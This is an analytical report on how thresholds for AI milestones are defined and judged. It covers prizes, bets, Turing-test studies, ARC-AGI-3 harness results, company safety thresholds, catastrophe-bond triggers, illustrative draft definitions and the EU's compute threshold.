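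Officials' words are a clue to what moved them. Trump spoke of destruction, guardrails and China, which match the warnings, the incidents and the old rivalry better than they match a claim that a model had become as capable as people. "Super Intelligence" in the task force's name refers to systems beyond human ability, the subject of the extinction warnings. Brockman's remark may still have had a minor influence by making the warnings more believable.

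Other measures had separate origins. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on such remote access in September 2024, two years before anyone at OpenAI mentioned an AGI era.

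By contrast, the government's response to a specific technical finding has an obvious cause. Anthropic and OpenAI told officials that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. The New York Times reported that by early December the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause that research. The companies' joint statement of 5 December said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The agency's own experts could examine these findings, unlike the talk of an AGI era.

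### Whether disputed claims move armies

Mako argues that "even disputed or outright misunderstood claims can shape doctrine, procurement, and diplomacy" long before anyone has settled the facts. He gives no examples, but the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s is a good one. American officials believed, partly because of an air show near Moscow, that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than it was. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. Spy-plane photographs later showed that the gap did not exist.

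The UN talks count against the diplomatic part of Mako's argument. After disputed claims in 2021 and 2026, the states that opposed a treaty kept opposing it. AlphaGo doesn't support his argument either, because nobody disputed that it had won. DeepSeek supports it better, since a widely misread cost figure helped cause the alarm of January 2025, but the clearest results were bans on DeepSeek's app.

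A claim of a first may still change military doctrine and procurement when it does not change diplomacy. The bomber programme needed a majority in Congress and a president's signature, whereas a treaty under the convention needs the consent of Russia and the United States, which have the most to lose from it. An army that believes its enemy has drones that choose their own targets can order similar drones, or defences against them, without anyone else's consent, and it may not publish its reasons.

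The public record contains one apparent example of a claimed first influencing government policy. The Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, about a year and a half after the headlines on Libya. But the original dated from November 2012, and Pentagon rules require officials to renew such directives within ten years. The new version also kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged.

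Ukraine would make a better test case. Its rules forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Mako. If Kyiv relaxes them and officials cite the 2024 test, a disputed claim will have changed doctrine. If they cite Russian jamming instead, the change would probably have come without the claim, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

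## What happened when the threshold was set in advance

Investors and governments reacted to most claims of a first without an agreed way to tell whether they were true. In a few cases, somebody wrote down beforehand what would count and who would judge it. Prizes, bets, forecasting questions and company safety policies all have such rules, known as resolution criteria. They worked best in chess. Elsewhere, people have often still disagreed about what to call an achievement after the criteria settled what the machine had done.

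### The Fredkin Prize

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat the world chess champion. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, one of the prize's smaller awards went to the builders of the first machine to play at master level. Another, of $10,000, went in 1989 to five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University whose machine, Deep Thought, was the first to reach international master level.

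Deep Blue won its match on 11 May 1997, and Peterson (1997) reported in the 2 August issue of *Science News* that its team had received the prize that week. Three of the builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, shared the money. Commentators were still arguing about whether the machine was intelligent, but the prize didn't depend on that. Kasparov suspected that people had chosen some of the moves, which would have mattered because only a program could win the prize, but he had no evidence that could have stopped the payment.

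The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* described the prize as an award for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. By that description, Chess Genius could have qualified in 1994, when it knocked Kasparov out of a tournament of fast games. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* adds that the computer had to win under standard tournament conditions. The single game Deep Blue won in February 1996 seems to meet even that condition, but the organisers did not pay then, so they must have required it to win a whole match.

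They also had little to define, because chess already had a champion, standard time controls and ratings that determined who was a master.

### Turing tests of five minutes and two hours

In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Alan Turing made a forecast that many people later treated as a pass mark. He expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that fooled 30% of questioners would fulfil the forecast, but Turing did not write that this would show intelligence.

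In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London with a pass threshold of 30% of judges. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute typed conversations. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. If the program had convinced one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30%, and with so few judges the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 17% to 53%. The character helped, since a judge who thinks he is talking to a foreign child will forgive bad grammar and ignorance.

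The organisers set the rule in advance and the program met it, but few AI researchers accepted the result as a milestone. They mainly objected that the rule was too easy.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, registered the design of their experiment in advance and published the results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest from an online panel. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

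| System | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| Eliza, the 1960s program | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over a real human significantly more often than chance. Without that instruction, they usually spotted the machine. The result is much better evidence than Goostman's, because the judges compared each machine directly with a person and the researchers also tested a weak old program. It fairly supports the claim that a machine has passed a five-minute Turing test. Jones and Bergen did not present it as proof of general intelligence, and the effect of one paragraph of instructions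 suggests that judges were responding largely to style.

A much harder version of the Turing test dates from 2002, when Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner names. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the high-level rules and leaves the detailed procedure to a committee. In each trial, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people online for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer must persuade at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A page on the prediction market Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, quotes a further rule that a session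 has at least three such trials.

Two hours is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, which judges had to divide between two partners. A judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something or ask for an opinion on a long story, so slang and a shy manner would help the candidate much less.

Kurzweil would have won the bet in 2014 if Goostman's result had counted, but he did not claim it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), a post about the wager, reports that he found the program lacking, published a transcript of his own conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims. He had already agreed on a harder test, so he and Kapor had nothing to argue about.

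The detailed rules also make the test expensive to hold, and even a capable program cannot win the bet until somebody holds it. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether an AI would pass the wager's test, and forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 85%. On Manifold, where Kurzweil wins only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces it, traders gave him a 60% chance. Some of the difference may come from doubt that anyone will organise the sessions, though the figures may also come from different months.

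### The Clay prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute defined its Navier–Stokes problem even more precisely than the chess prize defined its champion. The official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), requires a proof of any one of four statements, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". Statements C and D allow a blowup under an outside force, as long as the force is smooth. In C, where the fluid fills all of space, the force must also fade quickly with distance and time, while in D, where the flow repeats in space, it must fade only with time.

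Statements A and C could both have been true, because A concerns every smooth starting flow without a force, while C needs only one bad combination of flow and force. The proof that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026 establishes C and D, but it left open whether a fluid can blow up without a force, which many people had thought of as the real question. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof answers that question. Since zero is a smooth force, a blowup without any force also satisfies C or D, so both proofs may qualify for the same million dollars.

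The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which prints the version adopted in 2018, makes it difficult to argue that the forced example misses the point of the Navier–Stokes problem. For most of the seven problems, the institute may give a small consolation prize if a counterexample is found but the problem remains open in a slightly reformulated version. That rule doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, where a solution in either direction goes through the standard procedure. However, the institute keeps the sole right to decide whether a solution satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description.

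The institute can award a prize only after a solution has appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. If the institute then finds that the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. Even if journals had published the two proofs on the day each was released, the institute could not have awarded the prizes before September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for the Riemann hypothesis.

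In practice both will take longer. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as computer code without a paper in English, and the institute does not consider supplementary material that authors send it. The institute can relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably right. *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (Naru News, 2026) recounts that the only Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came in 2010, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman began putting his proof online. Perelman never sent the proof to a journal, and he turned the money down.

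The wait was designed for proofs that people have to read. Hardly anyone doubts that the two 2026 proofs are correct, because several computer programs have checked them. General acceptance may come quickly. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics, but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The two years could still help the institute decide who deserves the credit. The rules do not award the prize to whoever was first, but let the institute divide it among several solvers and include the author of earlier published work if a solution depends crucially on it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose cascade of flows both teams used, are obvious candidates.

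OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. There is no way to claim it, because the institute accepts no submissions and no requests to recognise a solution. The institute has never had to decide whether a company can win. The rules mention awards to "one person" and to solvers' heirs, so they were presumably written with human beings in mind, but a company can also be a person in law.

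The institute is a good judge in one respect, since it gains nothing from choosing either team. But it does not have to explain its decisions, and the records of its deliberations normally stay closed for 50 years. If it gives the Navier–Stokes prize to only some of the claimants, the others may never learn why.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games, before GPT-6 Astra played them. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. It is slightly harder to beat than a typical player's performance because it leaves out everyone who gave up. In one of the two set-ups, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline. ARC Prize says this was a surprise, because its staff had guessed before the launch that people would still use fewer moves than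 machines even after machines could finish the games.

The rules were less clear about what software Astra could use. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

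The harness mattered more than how hard the model was set to think. With its reasoning effort at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. The better run was cheaper too, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. (People were cheaper than either, since ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.)

OpenAI had raised this problem before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol stuck on the first level of a game with the official harness, but solving all six levels with OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it was right that the official harness hid some of what its models could do. ARC Prize kept the official harness for comparing companies, and now reports both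 results with labels.

News coverage did not always keep the labels. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so nobody could accuse it of inventing that caveat after seeing Astra's score. It also wrote that it expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra does not meet that expectation, whatever it did with the adapter. OpenAI's launch post still quoted warm praise from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model the foundation had tested.

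### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published ten tasks as the terms of a bet they made on 30 December 2024, soon after Brundage left OpenAI. According to *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. At those odds, the bet is a good one for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

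The two describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the groups seem to follow the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
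| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn arbitrary published proofs into a form computers can check |

A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide and may take months. They will consider whether each task could be done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed.

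There is no official count yet, since the panel has until after 2027 to make one. After Huang's announcement in September 2026, Marcus called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and pointed to the ten tasks. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news digest, reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two. This is a secondhand report of one bettor's opinion, and it covers a single model, while the bet allows several systems. *2025 in AI predictions* records an earlier low forecast from Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

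Translating proofs into a form computers can check looks the closest to done, given the millions of lines of Lean that AI models wrote in 2026, but the test is stricter than it sounds. After complaints from the mathematician Daniel Litt, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries and suggested requiring 20 successes out of 20. Among the papers OpenAI released in October that had code, Buzzard found that the code stated the main theorem in about 87%. A system with that success rate would get 20 out of 20 only about 6% of the time. OpenAI may have chosen narrower theorems on purpose in some papers, so its models may well be more reliable than this.

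ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging evidence on video games, but its games are small and turn-based, so they cover far less than "almost any new video game". The judges will have the most trouble with discoveries. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result with little human help, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a panel could reasonably disagree about whether a proof built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method shifted a paradigm.

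Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this, because a system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete six of the ten tasks and still need two from the hardest group to pass. Very few people, if any, could do eight.

This doesn't make the bet unfair, because Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would show its absence. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list, which includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do. She quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who says that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He is right that AI has not met the list's standard, but failing a test that nearly everyone fails is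 weak evidence that a system is not general.

### A forecast that depended on old exams

Metaculus also asks its users when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. The question dates from 2020, before large language models were widely available, and was meant to be concrete. A single system had to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, and score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense. It also had to do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

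Each of these was a sensible milestone in 2020, but most have since caused problems. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, so there is no jury to award the medal. Language models soon beat 90% on the original Winograd schemas, but researchers, Marcus among them, concluded that the test had failed to measure common sense. People are therefore left to argue over what would count as a "robust version".

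The most awkward rule is that the system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams during training. It was meant to stop a program from memorising the test, but companies now train models on much of the public web, which contains many practice exams. Almost any leading model has probably broken the rule, and outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish their training data. A model that solves research problems in mathematics could therefore fail to qualify because of this rule.

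*Montezuma's Revenge* poses a different problem because few companies have any reason to test a general model on a 1984 game under these limits. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by letting their judges decide what was feasible. A Metaculus forecaster has to predict both AI progress and how strictly the site's staff will interpret the question's old wording. The published date reflects both predictions, though people often quote it as a forecast of AGI.

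### Anthropic's thresholds for biology

Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy brings the company obligations instead of prestige. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic must protect the model more strictly. The company writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it.

Anthropic first tightened its protections in this way in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. In 2026 its policy had a lower threshold for weapons of known kinds and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher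 one.

Treating a model as having reached a threshold is partly a declaration, in Searle's sense. Anthropic has the authority to apply its own safeguards, so the decision takes effect even if the model turns out to be less dangerous than the company feared. Some evidence suggests that such caution comes early. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of 153 beginners in a real laboratory to get help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks. However, the models were more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and people other than novices might also misuse a model.

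The November judgment could be wrong. Anthropic's incentives were the opposite of OpenAI's in September, because answering "not yet" lets it sell the model with fewer restrictions. Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His agreement is some evidence for the judgment, though he relied largely on results that the company had chosen to publish. If the judgment is wrong, that might become clear only after someone has used the model to do harm.

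### What kept the disputes short

| Threshold | Rule | Judge | Met by December 2026? | Did people accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize, 1980 | Beat the world chess champion at standard time controls | The prize's organisers | Yes, 1997 | Yes, with payment inside twelve weeks |
| Reading contest, 2014 | Fool 30% of judges in five minutes | The contest's organisers | Yes, by one judge | Mostly not |
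| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Be chosen as the human at least as often as a real person | Participants, under a registered design | Yes, with the right instructions | Largely, as a result about short conversations |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, 2002 | Two-hour interviews and a ranking | Three judges, under a committee | Still open | Both sides still accept the rules |
| Clay, Navier–Stokes | Prove one of four statements | The Clay Mathematics Institute | Proved, but too early for an award | Correctness yes, credit no |
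| Clay, Riemann hypothesis | Prove the 1859 statement | The Clay Mathematics Institute | Proved, but too early for an award | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve new games in no more moves than people | ARC Prize | With one harness, not with the other | The scores yes, their meaning no |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | A panel both men accept | No official count; Marcus reportedly says one or two | Still open |
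| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests by one system | The site's staff | Hard to show on the written terms | Users dispute the terms |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Serious help with existing kinds | Anthropic | Treated as met | Little dispute, since it errs towards caution |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Serious help with new kinds | Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic | Outsiders can check only part of it |

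An independent judge is useful but evidently not enough. The Reading contest had judges and a rule, but its result persuaded few people because the organisers attached a famous name to an easy test. The standards for chess and the Riemann hypothesis worked better because the people who cared most about the result had accepted them long before any machine came near meeting them. When the result arrived, critics could dispute its importance but had no rival definition of the event.

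A rule that leaves some test conditions open causes a different sort of argument. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a character to play, and Astra's rose by more than half with a different harness. Once ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores and the set-up used for each, it and OpenAI had little left to dispute about them, though they could still disagree about which score mattered.

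Exact wording prevents disputes in subjects that mostly stay the same, such as chess and mathematics, but it can go out of date in a subject that changes quickly, as happened with the Metaculus question. Marcus and Brundage gave their judges wide discretion, which should protect their bet from outdated clauses. However, neither of them can be sure beforehand how the panel will rule on an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

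## How to define a threshold in advance

A usable threshold has six parts. Its writers must describe the achievement and its conditions, rule known borderline cases in or out, and list the evidence they will accept. They must also name a judge with no stake in the answer, state what happens if the judge says yes, and agree how to revise the rule. Most definitions of AI firsts cover only the achievement. Microsoft and OpenAI's contract made billions of dollars depend on the arrival of AGI, but until October 2025 OpenAI's own board decided whether it had arrived.

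Writers also tend to forget to state which date counts. The manufacturer in Ukraine described its drone test about two years after the test, and mathematicians may finish a proof weeks before they release it. Writers should also state whether a threshold covers events that happened before they wrote it, because the real first may be an old case that nobody thought to count.

### Wind speeds and approval dates

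Insurers learned the value of precise wording from catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose their money to the issuer, an insurer or government, if a particular disaster strikes. The Daily Star reports a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and its bondholders over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. PwC's *Basis risk in parametric insurance* explains that an independent third party measures the event and payment follows automatically, without a long process of proving losses.

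Drug companies use a similar device in mergers when buyer and seller disagree about what an experimental drug is worth. The buyer promises a further payment if the FDA approves the drug by a certain date. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene for $74 billion in November 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $6.4 billion if the FDA approved three drugs, each by its own deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *As expected, former Celgene shareholders sue Bristol Myers Squibb for $6.4B*. The FDA approved one of them, a lymphoma treatment called liso-cel, on 5 February 2021, 36 days late, so the company owed nothing.

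Nobody disputed the date, but UMB Bank, acting for the shareholders, sued Bristol Myers, claiming that it had not made "diligent efforts" to win approval. The bank alleged that the company left necessary information out of its first application and prepared badly for inspections of two factories, according to BioPharma Dive. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a judge let the bank pursue a claim that the company had acted in bad faith when it took the payment rights off the stock exchange.

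An observable trigger can show whether something happened, but not whether a party that stood to gain from a delay caused it. The AGI clause had the same weakness after October 2025, because only OpenAI could ask the expert panel to verify AGI. It would be better if whoever judges the claim could also start the process. The Celgene deal also shows the danger of an all-or-nothing deadline. If the payment had shrunk by a fixed amount for each month of delay, there would have been much less to sue over.

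### The price of an observable trigger

Hurricane Beryl badly damaged Jamaica in 2024, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not meet the bond's condition. Hurricane Melissa, a stronger storm, struck in October 2025, and Jamaica had the full $150 million by December (the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* covers both storms). Insurers call a mismatch between trigger and loss, as with Beryl, "basis risk". Artemis, a trade publication on such bonds, notes that a technically strong hurricane could also trigger a payment without causing the bond's sponsor any loss.

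Suppose, for illustration, that an island buys a bond that pays $100 million in any year when the wind at its airport reaches a set speed. A simulation of 1,000 years gives these results:

| | Years with serious damage | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Bond pays | 35 | 10 |
| Bond does not pay | 15 | 940 |

The bond pays in 35 of the 50 bad years, or 70%, and 10 of its 45 payments, about 22%, come in years with little damage. If the island asked for a lower wind speed to trigger payment, the bond might pay in 80 years, including 45 of the 50 bad ones. It would then pay in 90% of the bad years, but 44% of its payments would come in years with little damage. The average payout would also rise from $4.5 million a year to $8 million, which the island would have to cover through its premiums.

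An AI threshold uses a test score or some other observable fact to stand in for what people actually care about, such as general intelligence or a machine's decision to kill. The threshold can be met when that thing is absent, or not met when it is present. No threshold rules out both errors, so the people who write it have to decide which is worse. A prize committee should set a hard test, because a wrong award is embarrassing and permanent while a late one does little harm. A regulator worried about biological weapons should set a test that is easy to meet and accept some false alarms. One definition of AGI can't serve both purposes well.

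The three drafts below are illustrations. They borrow from published definitions where those exist, but no body has adopted them.

### Draft one: a kill by an autonomous weapon

> A weapon has killed autonomously if, after activation, its software chose the object or person it attacked, no human had chosen that target or approved that attack, and somebody died as a result. Choosing an area, a site or a type of target does not count as choosing a target. Accidents count, and so do attacks by weapons that a crew was supervising. Mines that explode where they lie do not count. If the software chose a person as its target, the judge records this separately.

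The evidence must include the weapon's program, its logs or an admission by the side that used it. If the evidence comes only from the other side in a war, the case stays "probable" until someone outside the war examines that evidence. The only consequence is an entry in a public register.

The first hard case is the US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in Iraq in 2003. On Paul Scharre's account, the crew readied the launchers and the system fired by itself, so the death qualifies even though the weapon was defensive and the killing was a mistake. People who find this absurd are probably thinking of a narrower act, such as a machine hunting people, so the draft records those cases separately. The earliest date could also move back by sixty years if naval records showed that a submarine crew in the Second World War had fired a homing torpedo at a convoy without choosing a ship,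 and that men had died.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case because the US directive leaves room for argument about whether the gas station was its target. Under the draft, choosing a site is not choosing a target, so the deaths count as probable, and will count as established if an outsider confirms what the program did. But the same rule would cover a missile that picks one of the parked aircraft after a pilot fires it at a military airfield, and many officers would say the pilot made the decision that mattered. This is another example of basis risk, but a rule that treated choosing a site as choosing a target would exclude the Zaporizhzhia drone.

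### Draft two: an approved drug that AI discovered

> AI has discovered an approved drug if two conditions are met. The FDA or the European Medicines Agency has approved a medicine whose active molecule no regulator had approved before, and dated records show that a program proposed that exact molecule, on a list of at most 1,000, before any person did. Chemists may choose from the program's list. A program that only scores molecules people have drawn does not count, whatever its method. New uses for old medicines are recorded separately.

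The limit of 1,000 structures is arbitrary, but without some limit a developer could have a program print billions and claim credit for whichever one chemists later found useful.

Baricitinib fails the main test because it was already on sale for arthritis when BenevolentAI proposed it for COVID-19, so it belongs on the separate list of new uses. The draft definition does not depend on why the software picked it, because records can show who proposed a drug and when, but specialists may argue for decades about why it works.

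The FDA has not yet decided whether to approve zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. Under the draft, the drug qualifies only if software, rather than a chemist, first drew the molecule, so it no longer matters whether a physical simulation counts as AI. The developers say the simulation assessed compounds, which is scoring, not drawing, so on that evidence the drug does not qualify. The company's design files could change the answer.

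It is easy to check whether a drug has been approved, but not whether a program or a chemist designed the molecule. Companies could provide evidence with little effort by depositing the program's list of proposed molecules with an outside party before chemists make any of them. Whoever judges the claim should also require the company to submit the same account of who did what that it gave the patent office. The company could not then tell investors that the machine did everything and tell the patent office that its chemists did the inventive part.

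### Draft three: AGI, as one line or several

> A system is AGI if it does at least as well as the median of a random sample of adults in each of ten broad abilities, on tests its developer has not seen. The developer must name the model and the software around it before testing, and may not change either between tests.

The ten abilities could come from Google DeepMind's 2026 list or from the one that Hendrycks and colleagues took from intelligence research. Under the draft, the verdict for GPT-6 Astra is "not shown". The model's result on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, and the rule would have required OpenAI to choose a harness in advance. For several abilities, nobody has published a comparison with ordinary adults.

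The other hard case is a product that sends each question to whichever of several specialised models is best at it. The draft allows such a product, though Goertzel would not have, provided that it chooses the model without human help and goes through all ten tests unchanged. Testing memory gives some protection, because a set of models that can't use in one task what it learned in another should do badly on that test.

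The bigger problem is the threshold itself. Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile of adults in nine abilities and the 45th in the tenth, while system B is at the 51st in all ten. Only B is AGI under the draft, yet nearly any employer would prefer A. If the rule used the average instead, A would pass easily with a score of 90, but so would a system with superb scores in nine abilities and no memory. Measurement error would also fail some systems that deserve to pass. If such a system has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, and the tests are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

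Reporting ten separate graded scores would avoid most of these problems. Readers could see that A is weak in one ability and B is mediocre in all of them, and a small error would change one score slightly instead of reversing the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores, and DeepMind's levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", could serve as the grades. A school could look at the scores for knowledge, and a factory owner could look at those for physical planning.

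Separate scores for different abilities don't give a single date for a milestone, but contracts and laws need a yes or a no. Each consequence in them should therefore depend on the one measure that matters for it. A rule about AI that speeds up AI research, for example, should depend on how much of a laboratory's work the system can do, not on whether it can also follow the plot of a film.

### When the threshold becomes a target

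The most common objection to a published threshold is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A developer who knows the test can train a model for it. Companies may also want to avoid the obligations that come with crossing a threshold, and they can do so by testing a model with a weak harness or arranging its training so that it barely escapes the definition. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, warns that each regulatory definition creates incentives for designs that "comply technically" while getting around its purpose.

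How much this matters depends on the gap between the measure and what it is meant to capture. IBM spent years building a machine solely to beat the world chess champion, and this was fair because beating the champion was the achievement. A multiple-choice exam meant to measure understanding is much easier to exploit. Test writers can narrow the gap by using new problems each time, keeping them secret until after the test, and then publishing them so that outsiders can check the marking. This means they have to keep inventing problems, and everyone else has to trust them until the problems are published.

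Another objection is that nobody can foresee which ability will matter. Forecasters in 2020 chose college entrance exams and an Atari game as signs of general AI, and both look dated now. This is a strong argument against treating a list of criteria as complete, but a weaker one against having a list, because a definition can include a residual clause letting the judge add cases that fit the definition's purpose but not its wording. Such a clause suits a safety rule, where missing a danger is the more serious mistake. It is a poor fit for a prize, because the losers would say that the judge had changed the rules for a favourite.

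### The EU's 10²⁵ operations

The best-known numerical threshold in AI law is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimal places). The model then counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

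The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to work out beforehand. Ten thousand chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and 40% of that in practice, reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues value this highly because regulators want to know about a model before its release, and the other measures in their comparison were all worse for that purpose. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the AI company Cohere, argues against using computation because it is not the same as capability or risk. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between computation and capability has weakened, because developers now get large gains from extra training after the main run and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers.

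Growth in computation is a reason to raise a computation threshold over time, while more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. Computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continued, a threshold set level with the largest models at the end of 2023 would be 64 to 125 times below the largest models three years later, so it would cover many models far from the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods achieve the same ability with less computation, so a model below the threshold today may do what only models above it could do before.

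The choice of threshold depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the leading 10 to 20 models. At the old rate of growth, a threshold raised tenfold would be as outdated as before in only about a year and a half.

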